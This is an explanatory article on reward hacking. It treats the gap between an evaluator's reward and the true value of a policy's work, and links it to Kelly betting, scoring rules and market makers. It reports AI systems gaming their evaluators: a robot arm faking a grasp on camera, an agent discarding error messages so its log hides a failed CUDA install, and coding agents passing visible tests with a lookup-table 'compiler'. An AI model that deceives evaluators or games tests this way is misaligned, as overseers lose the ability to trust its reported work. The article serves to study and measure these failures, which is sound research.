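# How much reward a policy can extract from an evaluator's mistaken beliefs

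## What does it mean to profit from an evaluator's mistaken beliefs?

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system does some work, an evaluator scores it, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The system's *policy* is the rule that decides what it does, though the word often refers to the trained model itself. The evaluator may be a person, another model or a fixed procedure such as a suite of software tests, and the score is the policy's *reward*. The *true value* of a piece of work is its worth by the standard the evaluator means to apply. Reward and true value differ when the evaluator is wrong about what the policy did. *Reward hacking* means gaining reward by exploiting such errors, without the improvement the evaluator wanted.

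Profiting from an evaluator's mistaken beliefs resembles betting against mispriced odds. A bettor who knows the real chances has an edge, and there are theorems about how much an edge is worth. But unlike a bettor, who usually can't affect the outcome, a policy produces the work that the evaluator judges, so it can change how often the evaluator is wrong.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post on joint work with DeepMind's safety team, describes an early case. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one that came closer to the goal. An algorithm fitted a reward function to their choices, and the policy learned to maximise it. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to hold its manipulator between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene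 so that the evaluators could judge depth.

These evaluators wanted the right outcome but mistakenly believed it had happened, so the policy collected reward for a grasp that never took place. Trial and error can produce this result without any plan to cheat.

### Overpayment, its change, and the loss of true value

Let $R(\pi)$ be the average reward of a policy $\pi$, and $V(\pi)$ the average true value of its work in the same units. The policy's *overpayment* is

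$$O(\pi) = R(\pi) - V(\pi).$$

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the same difference the evaluation error. The error depends on both the policy and the evaluator, so the same evaluator may give one policy too much reward and another too little.

Often the interesting question is what training changed. For that one needs a *reference policy* $\pi_0$, a trusted starting point such as the model before training. Subtracting the two overpayments and rearranging gives

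$$O(\pi) - O(\pi_0) = \big[R(\pi) - R(\pi_0)\big] + \big[V(\pi_0) - V(\pi)\big].$$

For any two policies, the change in overpayment equals the rise in reward plus the fall in true value. If the new policy earns at least as much reward as the old one, the fall in true value cannot exceed the change in overpayment, so a limit on the change also limits the fall. Li and colleagues state this inequality for the case where $\pi$ is the best policy by reward and $\pi_0$ the best by true value. A rise in overpayment doesn't imply a fall in true value, because the two can rise together.

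Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured these quantities on real people. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used in the robot-hand work and later applied to language models. They trained models on two tasks and had time-limited evaluators judge the output before and after training. On questions about long passages, with a reward model fitted to a public collection of human preferences, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points. If approval is the reward and correctness is the true value, the excess of reward over true value rose by 11.2 points. Both figures are needed, because the fall in correctness leaves out most of what happened to the evaluators, and the 11.2-point rise alone would make the model sound much worse than it was.

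### Judging from partial observations

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models how such errors enter training. The policy sees the full state of its environment. The evaluator sees only an observation $o$, such as a video or a log file, and forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$, which assigns a probability to each sequence of events $s$ that might have produced it. Each sequence has a true value $G(s)$. The evaluator sees only the observable part of the sequence, so it assigns the value $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$, the expected value of $G$ under its belief.

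In RLHF, the evaluator compares pairs and is assumed to prefer $s$ to $s'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\beta(G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s'))\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how sharply choices follow perceived differences. A training algorithm built on the assumption that the evaluator saw everything then recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, and the policy maximises the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. Comparisons determine $G_{\text{obs}}$ only up to an additive constant, so the learned reward model's overestimate of $G$ has no definite level. The change in this overestimate relative to a reference policy is still well defined, because the constant cancels.

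Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's error into an overestimate and an underestimate:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)).$$

Averaging these over a policy's work gives $O(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$. A policy can therefore raise its overpayment by causing more overestimates or by removing underestimates.

Causing overestimates is called *deceptive inflation*. Formally, both $\bar E^+$ and the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ must be higher than under the reference policy. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent must install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips, while the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages. If the log never mentions CUDA, the agent may have skipped the step, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the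 failure. When the evaluator gives too little weight to the possibility of a hidden failure, the agent earns the most reward by hiding errors.

Reducing an evaluator's underestimates is often harmless, but it becomes *overjustification* when both $\bar E^-$ and true value are lower than under the reference policy. The policy then leaves the evaluator better informed but worse off. In a second scenario, an agent installs NumPy, a numerical library whose default settings print nothing on success. The evaluator dislikes long logs. In a simulation where the evaluator gave a silent log only a 10% chance of meaning success, the trained policy switched on verbose output. The evaluator then judged the policy without error, so its average overestimate was zero. But the policy was worse than the best one, a quiet installation, which the evaluator would have underrated by 2.25 units of reward on average.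 An evaluator's beliefs can therefore do harm even when they cause no overestimates.

When the evaluator's trust in an empty log as a sign of success was set at 90%, the policy skipped the installation and left the log empty. The evaluator's average overestimate was 4.5 units.

Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, gave a household example in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who would rather play than clean can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is inflation. The child can also carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents notice, which is overjustification. This disturbs the parents, who are trying to watch television. Emmons also said that the definitions deliberately leave out the agent's inner reasoning and describe the behavior that trial and error selects.

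The paper's main result connects the two failures to training. Suppose that observations are a deterministic function of what happened, that $\pi$ is optimal by $G_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $G$, and that $\pi_0$ is optimal by $G$ but not by $G_{\text{obs}}$. Then $\pi$ exhibits deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi_0$. The proof takes a few lines. The policy $\pi$ looks better and is worse, so both brackets in the identity for the change in overpayment are positive. Substituting the two kinds of error gives

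$$\big[\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^+(\pi_0)\big] + \big[\bar E^-(\pi_0) - \bar E^-(\pi)\big] > 0,$$

and at least one bracket must be positive. If it is the first, $\pi$ meets the definition of deceptive inflation; if it is the second, overjustification. The argument works for any pair of policies where one looks better and is worse. Optimality matters only because it guarantees that the pair is of this kind.

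In the programming half of the study by Wen and colleagues, a crude training reward gave each program 1 if it passed the two simplest unit tests. Human approval rose by 14.3 points while correctness barely changed, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. For yes-or-no verdicts, the error rate is the sum $\bar E^+ + \bar E^-$ and overpayment is the difference $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$. Both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all of the change came from more false approvals rather than fewer rejections of good programs.

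Lang and colleagues also note that average reward equals average true value if the evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the work, knows how the environment behaves, and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Individual judgements may still be wrong, but the errors cancel out on average. They call these assumptions unrealistic, but the result shows that when average reward exceeds average true value, it is because the evaluator's beliefs fit a different policy from the one that did the work.

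### A grader that pays 0.9

For example, suppose a grader runs a few visible tests on each program and gives a reward equal to its estimated probability that the program works. With an earlier model, 90% of the programs that passed these tests worked, so the grader gives 0.9 to any program that passes and 0 to any that fails. A working program is worth 1 and a broken one 0. All of the new policy's programs pass the visible tests, but only 60% of them work. Its average reward is 0.9 and its average true value is 0.6, so its excess reward averages 0.3 per program.

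The 0.3 is a net figure. The grader gives each broken program 0.9 too much reward and each working one 0.1 too little, so overestimates add 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to the average reward and underestimates subtract 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. A grader who knew this policy's record would give every program a reward of 0.6. Each reward would still be wrong, but the errors would average to zero. Such a grader is *calibrated* on this policy, meaning that 60% of the programs it gives a 0.6 probability of working do work.

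Whether the new policy did any damage depends on the reference policy. Take two possible earlier models, for both of which 90% of passing programs worked and no failing program did:

| Policy | Programs that pass | Average reward | True value | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger earlier model | 80% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Weaker earlier model | 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| New policy | 100% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

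Against the stronger model, reward rose by 0.18 while true value fell by 0.12, which widened the gap between them by 0.30. Against the weaker model, the gap widened by the same amount even though true value rose by 0.15, because reward rose by 0.45.

Definitions of reward hacking differ on this point. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require the reward to correlate with true value under a base policy, and count a policy as hacking if its true value falls below the base policy's. By this definition, the new policy is a hack if the stronger model is the base, where reward and true value correlate at about 0.80, but not if the weaker model is the base, even though the evaluator over-rewards the new policy by the same amount in both cases. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward "unhackable" if raising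 it can never lower the true reward. They prove that, over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it is a rescaling of the true reward or one of the two is constant. Nearly every imperfect evaluator is therefore exploitable in principle, so it is more useful to ask how much a policy can gain by exploiting it.

Similar graders exist in practice. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature alone, and held-out tests combined the same features. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones under each of three search methods. Across all runs, the 90th-percentile gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. One submission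 was a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table.

Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) is stricter, and also requires a monitor to find signs of an exploit, such as values copied from the visible tests, when a solution passes visible tests but fails hidden ones. An accidental bug and a lookup table can receive the same amount of undeserved reward. Overpayment and the bounds on it include both.

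### Measuring the distance between belief and truth

Bounds on excess reward are usually stated in terms of how far the evaluator's beliefs are from the truth. For example, a grader might assign a passing program a 0.9 probability of working and a 0.1 probability of being broken, when the true probabilities for this policy's passing programs are 0.6 and 0.4.

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Here it is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. It equals the overpayment because a program is worth either 0 or 1. If a working program were worth \$100, the overpayment would be \$30, but the distance would still be 0.3.

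*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average log-ratio of two distributions, taken under the first of them. With truth first and belief second it is

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} = -0.2433 + 0.5545 \approx 0.311 \text{ nats}.$$

A *nat* is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. The divergence here is the average advantage in log-probability, per program, of a forecaster who says 60% over one who says 90%. It is also a growth rate for a bettor's wealth. Reversing the order, with belief first, gives 0.226. A grader who was sure that every passing program works would have an infinite divergence from the truth, though its average reward would be only 0.4 too high.

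*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Formally, it is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the two quantities and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Before any check, the uncertainty about whether one of this policy's programs works is 0.673 nats. Every program passes the visible tests, so the mutual information between passing and working is zero. Suppose the grader adds a check that catches half of the broken programs and never fails a working one. The mutual information between this check's result and whether the program works is 0.223 nats, about a third of the original uncertainty. Mutual information can also measure how much the policy's choices depend on where the grader's errors lie.

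### Mistaken facts and mistaken values

Overpayment as defined here comes from errors about what happened. An evaluator can also hold the wrong standard, and no amount of better observation would repair that. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, keep the two apart in their notation. A piece of work has features $\omega$, present to a degree $\lambda(\omega)$. The evaluator believes they are present to a degree $\epsilon(\omega)$ and attaches a value $r(\omega)$ to each. The overpayment for that piece of work is then

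$$\sum_\omega \big[\epsilon(\omega) - \lambda(\omega)\big]\, r(\omega).$$

The same values $r$ multiply both terms, so if $r$ itself is wrong, the error appears in both reward and true value and drops out of the difference. A bound on how much reward exceeds true value therefore does not protect against errors in $r$.

Evaluators can be wrong about the facts even when all the evidence is on the screen. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily found defects that made the checks fail, but they often missed the others while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread evidence of the defect that was in front of them.

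The two kinds of error occur together in real reviews. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written code changes. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that they would have turned down about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. Agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote the code, so the rate may be out of date. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke something else, so an evaluator who believed that passing code works would be wrong about them. Others were rejected for style and poor fit with the project's conventions, which the tests did not measure. A reward for passing would be too high for these changes if the tests were meant to check whether a maintainer would accept the code, but not if they were meant to check only whether it works. Maintainer acceptance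 is itself a noisy standard, since the maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

### What a bound can limit

A theorem can hold overpayment down by limiting any of five things, and the 0.9 grader has all of them.

The grader's loss depends partly on the size of the belief error. A grader who believed 0.7 instead of 0.9 would overpay this policy by 0.1 per program. The loss also depends on the amount at stake. If the grader halves every payment and every program is worth half as much, the loss halves too, even though the grader's beliefs haven't changed.

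Limiting the change in behaviour can also bound the overpayment. The grader was right about the stronger earlier model, so all of the overpayment comes from how the new policy differs from it. If the new policy had to stay within a total variation distance of 0.1 from that model's mix of outcomes, at most 10% of all programs could change from working to broken but passing. Each change raises a program's overpayment by 1, from −0.1 to 0.9, so the average overpayment could not exceed 0.1.

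How much a policy can profit depends on its information about the evaluator's errors, as well as on the errors themselves. Suppose that on each task the visible tests miss exactly one of two shortcuts, with equal probability. A policy that can tell which one they miss has 0.693 nats (one bit) of information about the grader's error and can take the undetected shortcut every time. Without this information, the policy can only guess, and the tests catch it half the time.

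Finally, the total excess reward depends on how long the grader takes to correct its belief. If the excess is 0.3 per program and the grader never corrects its belief, the total over a thousand programs is 300. If it discovers the true rate after fifty programs and gives a reward of 0.6 from then on, the expected total is 15.

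## How much can a bettor win when the odds are wrong?

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games while bookmakers are still taking bets. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler should bet everything each time, doubling the money with every game. If the wire sometimes errs, betting everything still gives the highest expected wealth, but the first error leaves the gambler with nothing. Kelly therefore looked for the stakes that make wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets.

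### The growth rate

Suppose a ticket paying \$1 if outcome $x$ occurs costs $q(x)$ dollars. When the bookmaker takes no margin, these prices add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution, the one the odds imply. The true probabilities are $p(x)$. In each round the bettor spends all their wealth on tickets, putting a fraction $b(x)$ on outcome $x$. The bettor can still effectively hold back cash, because money spread in proportion to $q$ comes back unchanged whatever happens.

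If $x$ occurs, the bettor's wealth changes by a factor of $b(x)/q(x)$. After $n$ rounds, in which $x$ has occurred $N_x$ times,

$$W_n = W_0 \prod_x \left(\frac{b(x)}{q(x)}\right)^{N_x}.$$

Take logarithms and divide by $n$. By the law of large numbers, $N_x/n$ approaches $p(x)$, so the growth of log-wealth per round approaches

$$g = \sum_x p(x) \ln\frac{b(x)}{q(x)} = \sum_x p(x) \ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} - \sum_x p(x) \ln\frac{p(x)}{b(x)} = \mathrm{KL}(p\|q) - \mathrm{KL}(p\|b).$$

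The first term measures how wrong the odds are, and the second measures how far the stakes are from the true probabilities. The second term is never negative and is zero only when $b = p$. The best long-run rate is therefore $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, which the bettor reaches by staking in proportion to the true probabilities, without looking at the odds. Kelly showed that, with probability one, this bettor eventually gets ahead of anyone who uses a different fixed division of stakes, and stays ahead.

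Suppose a bookmaker takes bets on the programs from the earlier example, and the grader sets the odds. The grader believes that 90% of passing programs work, but only 60% do. A ticket on "works" costs \$0.90 and a ticket on "broken" costs \$0.10.

| Share staked on "works" | Factor if it works | Factor if broken | Growth (nats per round) | Typical factor per round | Expected factor per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
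| 99% | 1.10 | 0.10 | −0.864 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 90% (same as the odds) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% (the truth) | 0.67 | 4 | 0.311 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 8 | −0.071 | 0.93 | 3.33 |
| 0% | 0 | 10 | −∞ | 0 | 4 |

The informed bettor's wealth typically grows by a factor of 1.37 per round. The bettor who stakes 20% on "works" is right that the grader is too optimistic, but overcorrects. This bettor's probabilities are further from the true ones than the grader's are, as measured by KL divergence, so the bettor loses about 7% in a typical round. The bettor's *expected* wealth still more than triples each round, because a few very lucky sequences dominate the average. A bettor who stakes everything on "broken" has an expected wealth after ten rounds of about a million times the starting amount, but only about a 1 in 9,500 chance of having any money left.

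A bettor profits, then, when their beliefs are closer to the truth than the odds are, as measured by KL divergence. Other measures of accuracy can give the wrong answer. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three outcomes. The true probabilities are (0.10, 0.10, 0.80), the market's are (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) and the forecaster's are (0.64, 0.32, 0.04). The forecaster beats the market on the Brier score, which uses squared differences, but a Kelly bettor who trusts the forecast loses 28% in expectation on a single bet. The forecaster gave only 4% to the most likely outcome, which KL divergence penalizes much more heavily than squared error does. By KL divergence, the forecaster is further from the truth than the market, 2.09 nats against 1.46, so Kelly's formula correctly gives a loss.

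Gu and colleagues propose a different staking rule for forecasters who have an edge by some other score. For the Brier score, the bettor buys tickets in proportion to the forecast minus the price, and sells them where that difference is negative. The expected profit on each bet is positive whenever the forecaster beats the market on that score and the bet moves prices little enough, but the rule doesn't guarantee compound growth. In the example, a bettor who trades tickets equal to twice the difference gains \$0.14 on average.

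Kelly also considered bookmakers who keep a margin. A bettor who stakes everything against a 5% margin loses $\ln 1.05 \approx 0.049$ nats of growth per round to it, so holding some cash back is usually better. If no ticket's expected payout exceeds its price, the bettor does best by not betting.

### What private information is worth

Suppose the bettor sees a signal $y$ before each bet and stakes according to $p(x \mid y)$. The growth rate becomes

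$$\sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \ln\frac{p(x\mid y)}{q(x)} = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\ln\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(x)} + \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = I(X;Y) + \mathrm{KL}(p\|q).$$

A signal raises the best growth rate by exactly $I(X;Y)$, the mutual information between the signal and the outcome, whether or not the odds are right.

The extra check from the earlier example, which fails only broken programs and catches half of them, provides 0.223 nats of information. Suppose a bettor runs it privately. When the check fails, the bettor stakes everything on "broken" and wealth rises tenfold. When it passes, 75% of the programs work, so the bettor splits the stake 75:25 between "works" and "broken". Average growth is 0.534 nats per round, a factor of 1.71, compared with 1.37 without the check. If the bookmaker already quoted the correct 60% chance that a program works, the check would still give a growth factor of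 1.25 per round.

### A finite number of bets

Kelly's rate is a long-run result, and ten rounds are not a long run. Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025), in *A resource theory of gambling*, start from a version that holds exactly for any number of bets. If $\lambda$ is the distribution of outcomes that actually occurred, then

$$\ln\frac{W_n}{W_0} = n\big[\mathrm{KL}(\lambda\|q) - \mathrm{KL}(\lambda\|b)\big].$$

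Luck affects the informed bettor's wealth only through $\lambda$. If six of ten programs work, that wealth grows 22-fold, but if eight work, it shrinks to 62% of the starting amount. Even a bettor who knows exactly how wrong the odds are has about a 17% chance of losing money over ten rounds, because that is the chance that eight or more programs work.

A bettor can trade growth for safety. For a bettor who wants the best chance of reaching a given return, Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim find the optimal stakes, up to corrections that matter little when $n$ is large:

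$$b(x) \propto p(x)^{\eta}\, q(x)^{1-\eta}.$$

Setting $\eta = 1$ gives Kelly's stakes, and $\eta = 0$ copies the odds, so the bettor neither gains nor loses. With $\eta = 1/2$ the bettor in the example stakes 79% on "works". Compared with Kelly's stakes, this lowers growth from 0.311 to 0.223 nats per round and the chance of a loss over ten rounds from 17% to under 5%. A bettor who aims for growth above the Kelly rate needs $\eta > 1$, which means staking more aggressively than the true probabilities warrant, and the bet will probably fail.

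*Optimal Betting* (2025) uses the central limit theorem to measure how far wealth deviates from its long-run path. In the running example, log-wealth grows by $0.311\,n$ on average over $n$ rounds, with a standard deviation of about $0.878\sqrt{n}$. The average growth is close to the standard deviation after ten rounds (3.1 against 2.8) and 3.5 times as large after a hundred.

"Best" can also mean the highest median wealth after a fixed number of bets. Long (2026) solves this problem exactly in *Exact Finite-Horizon Quantile Kelly for Repeated Multi-Outcome Events*. With three programs and a 60% success rate, the bettor should bet as if the rate were two in three. At the grader's odds, this gives a median of 1.83 times the starting wealth, against 1.78 for Kelly's stakes. Long proves that the difference vanishes as the number of bets grows. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic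 Multiplicative Growth* (2026) shows, for a standard model of growth, that the best stake is strictly smaller than Kelly's if the bettor could hit a ruinous floor before the series ends.

None of this changes the size of the edge. A short horizon changes how hard a bettor should press it.

### AI models as bettors

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives AI models this problem in a realistic market. Each model starts with a bankroll and goes through the 2023–24 English Premier League football season one matchday at a time. It sees the fixtures and bookmakers' closing odds, uses decades of match and player data to write its own forecasting software, and places at least one bet, which may be tiny. The environment then settles the bets and releases the new results. The reward for each matchday is the change in log-wealth, so Kelly's strategy has the highest expected score.

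Five models played the season five times each, and every one lost money on average:

| Model | Average return | Log loss above the market's | Went broke in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | 0.016 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | 0.016 | No |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | 0.054 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | 0.068 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | 0.080 | Yes |

Log loss is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. Subtracting the market's log loss from a model's gives an estimate of $\mathrm{KL}(p\|b) - \mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, where $b$ is the model's forecast. A positive difference means that staking on that forecast would shrink the bankroll even at odds without a margin. All five differences are positive, and these odds carried a margin of about 5.3%.

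Poor staking made the losses worse. In 7 of the 25 runs, the model wrote code for Kelly staking and never used it. One run of Kimi K2.5 ended with an accidental bet of 98% of its remaining bankroll on Burnley against Luton. A person with two years' experience of football modelling, given a week to build a model, made 5.1% on 39 bets. That isn't strong evidence of an edge, since the person's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money. A single season is a small sample, and the models date from early 2026, so the table is limited evidence of what the newest models can do.

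A later test avoided the risk that models had seen the results in training. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, a 2026 paper, followed four AI agents through the tournament's 104 matches. Claude was the only agent to lose money overall. It cited the market price in every forecast but bet against the market 58% of the time. Bets against the market lost money for every agent except Grok, which made only five. The other agents' profits are weaker evidence of skill than they seem, because anyone who mostly backs favourites can do well in a tournament where favourites win.

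Gu and colleagues describe leaderboards that turn AI forecasts into prediction-market trades. Every agent lost money, even though several beat the market on standard measures of forecast accuracy. A bettor who forecasts more accurately than the market profits only by staking suitable amounts at prices that leave a gain after costs.

### Payment on belief

A policy that exploits a mistaken grader doesn't face these difficulties. It collects its reward when the grader forms a belief, before anyone knows the outcome, and it has no stake to lose. A rejected program earns nothing, but the next one can still earn the full 0.9.

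The overpayment therefore grows in proportion to the number of programs, and the Kelly rate does not limit it. In this example, the overpayment per program (0.30) and the Kelly rate (0.311 nats) are close only by coincidence. If the grader believed 0.65 and the truth were 0.35, the overpayment per program would still be 0.30, but the Kelly rate would be 0.19 nats. With a belief of 0.99 and a truth of 0.69, the Kelly rate would be 0.82 nats for the same overpayment.

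Kelly knew that the theorem depended on reinvestment. He described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should bet the whole dollar on the ticket with the highest expected return, and his winnings grow in proportion to the number of weeks. Against the 0.9 grader, he would buy tickets on "broken" and gain \$3 a week on average. The policy is in a similar position, but it doesn't have to stake the dollar.

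A policy has no stake to lose, which also changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.72, and a shortcut earns 0.9 if the tests miss it and nothing if they catch it. Training for average reward favours the shortcut whenever the tests miss it more than 80% of the time. A Kelly bettor would never stake everything on an 80% chance, whatever the odds, because one loss would leave nothing to bet with.

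### Settling against the truth

Kelly's limit applies to a policy only if someone later checks each judgement against the truth, and the result either affects how much the policy can stake next or carries a logarithmic penalty.

In the first version, developers give the policy a budget and let it bet on its own programs at the grader's odds. Each bet pays out once the program has been in use long enough to show whether it works, and the budget carries over between rounds. If 60% of the programs work, the budget can grow by at most 0.311 nats per round in the long run. To reach that rate, the policy has to split its stakes 60:40 between success and failure, so the grader can infer the correct success rate from the stakes.

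Unlike a gambler at a baseball game, the policy decides how good the programs are. If it broke all of them and bet that they would fail, its budget would grow tenfold each round. Developers could remove this incentive by allowing bets only on "works", which would also stop the policy from profiting from the grader's overestimate. A "works" ticket costs \$0.90, so the policy would profit only if more than 90% of its programs worked, and it could gain at most 11% per round.

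The logarithmic version needs no budget. *Adversarial Thermodynamics* (Arcos, Faist and colleagues, 2025) analyses an engine that extracts work from a single gas molecule in a divided box. One player sets the partition at $q$, and the other moves it to $b$ without knowing which side the molecule is on. When the molecule is on side $x$, the work gained is proportional to $\ln(b(x)/q(x))$. Work adds up from round to round, whereas a bettor's wealth multiplies, but the average gain is again proportional to $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) - \mathrm{KL}(p\|b)$. A policy whose settled reward was the logarithm of the same ratio would face the same limit.

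An ordinary refund, by contrast, can eliminate the excess reward, but only if the grader learns whether each program works. If the grader gives a reward of 0.9 on acceptance, then takes it back when the program turns out to be broken or adds 0.1 when it turns out to work, the final reward equals the true value, however wrong the grader's first belief was. If the grader learns the truth about only a tenth of the programs, the policy keeps the excess reward on the rest.

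The bets also have to be settled by the right standard. If a second set of tests settles them, Kelly's theorem limits only the gains from differences between the grader's beliefs and those tests, so a faulty program that both accept still earns undeserved reward. KellyBench settles its bets on real match results, which no model can alter, but the season ended before the models' training cutoffs, so their training data could include the results. In one run GPT-5.4 recalled that Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City but still followed its statistical model. A model that used such knowledge would have the equivalent of Kelly's private wire, and it would win its bets without the forecasting skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

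Even with honest settlement and a limit on the bettor's growth rate, whoever pays can still lose a very large amount. After fifty rounds at 0.311 nats per round, the bettor's wealth has typically grown by a factor of 5.7 million. Kelly's bookmaker quotes the same odds throughout, whereas a market maker changes its price in response to each bet.

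## Can an evaluator cap its losses by the way it sets prices?

A *market maker* is a trader or algorithm that always quotes a price and accepts bets at it. The economist Robin Hanson designed an automated market maker that raises the price of whatever people buy, which caps its total loss at an amount known before the first bet. He based the design on a method for paying a single forecaster.

### Paying for honest probabilities

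A *scoring rule* pays a forecaster $S(r, i)$ for reporting the distribution $r$ when outcome $i$ occurs. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule *proper* if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. A rule that pays the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome is not proper, because someone who believes an event is 60% likely does best by reporting 100%.

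Two rules that do qualify are the logarithmic rule, $S(r,i) = \ln r_i$, and the quadratic or Brier rule, which subtracts the squared error on each outcome. By a classical theorem, every proper rule comes from a convex function $G$:

$$S(r,i) = G(r) + \nabla G(r)\cdot(\mathbf{1}_i - r),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_i$ is the forecast that is certain of $i$. Averaged over the true probabilities $p$, the score of a report $r$ is the height at $p$ of the plane that touches $G$ at $r$. An honest, correct forecaster earns $G(p)$. Someone who holds the wrong forecast $q$ therefore gives up

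$$D_G(p,q) = G(p) - G(q) - \nabla G(q)\cdot(p-q),$$

the gap between the curve and the plane. This is a *Bregman divergence*; Ovcharov (2018), in *Proper scoring rules and Bregman divergence*, surveys the correspondence. For the logarithmic rule, $G(p) = \sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ and the gap is $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$. For the quadratic rule it is the squared distance $\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$.

When the grader forecasts 90% and the true rate is 60%, it loses 0.311 per program under the logarithmic rule and 0.18 under the quadratic rule. If it forecast 100% instead, its loss would be infinite under the logarithmic rule but only 0.32 under the quadratic rule.

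Properness assumes the forecaster cares only about average pay. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success. Under their quadratic rule, the honest report pays 93.75 on success and 43.75 on failure, an average of 81.25. A sufficiently cautious analyst would rather report 50%, which pays 75 either way. A policy trained to maximise average reward shouldn't have this problem, but a human trader might.

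### The logarithmic market scoring rule

*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) turned scoring rules into markets by letting forecasters share a single rule. Anyone may replace the current forecast with their own, and receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. The logarithmic version works like a shop that sells tickets.

Let $x_i$ be the number of tickets sold on outcome $i$, each paying \$1 if $i$ occurs. The market maker keeps track of a *cost function*,

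$$C(x) = b \ln \sum_i e^{x_i/b},$$

and charges $C(x') - C(x)$ for a purchase that changes the totals from $x$ to $x'$. The price of a very small purchase is the derivative of $C$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/b}}.$$

These prices are positive and add up to 1. The constant $b$ sets how many tickets it takes to move them. Taking logarithms gives $x_i - C(x) = b\ln p_i$, so a trader who moves the prices from $p$ to $p'$ makes a net gain, if $i$ occurs, of

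$$(x_i' - x_i) - \big(C(x') - C(x)\big) = b \ln\frac{p_i'}{p_i}.$$

Suppose the grader runs such a market on one program with $b = 10$. To open at a price of 0.90 for "works", it sets the totals as if it had already sold 22 more tickets on "works" than on "broken". A trader who knows the true 60% rate buys 17.9 tickets on "broken". The first costs about 10 cents and the last about 40, for a total of \$4.05.

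| Trader moves "works" from 0.90 to | Gain if it works | Gain if broken | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −1.82 | 9.16 | 2.57 |
| 0.60 (the truth) | −4.05 | 13.86 | 3.11 |
| 0.20 | −15.04 | 20.79 | −0.71 |
| Almost 0 | Unlimited loss | 23.03 | Unlimited loss |

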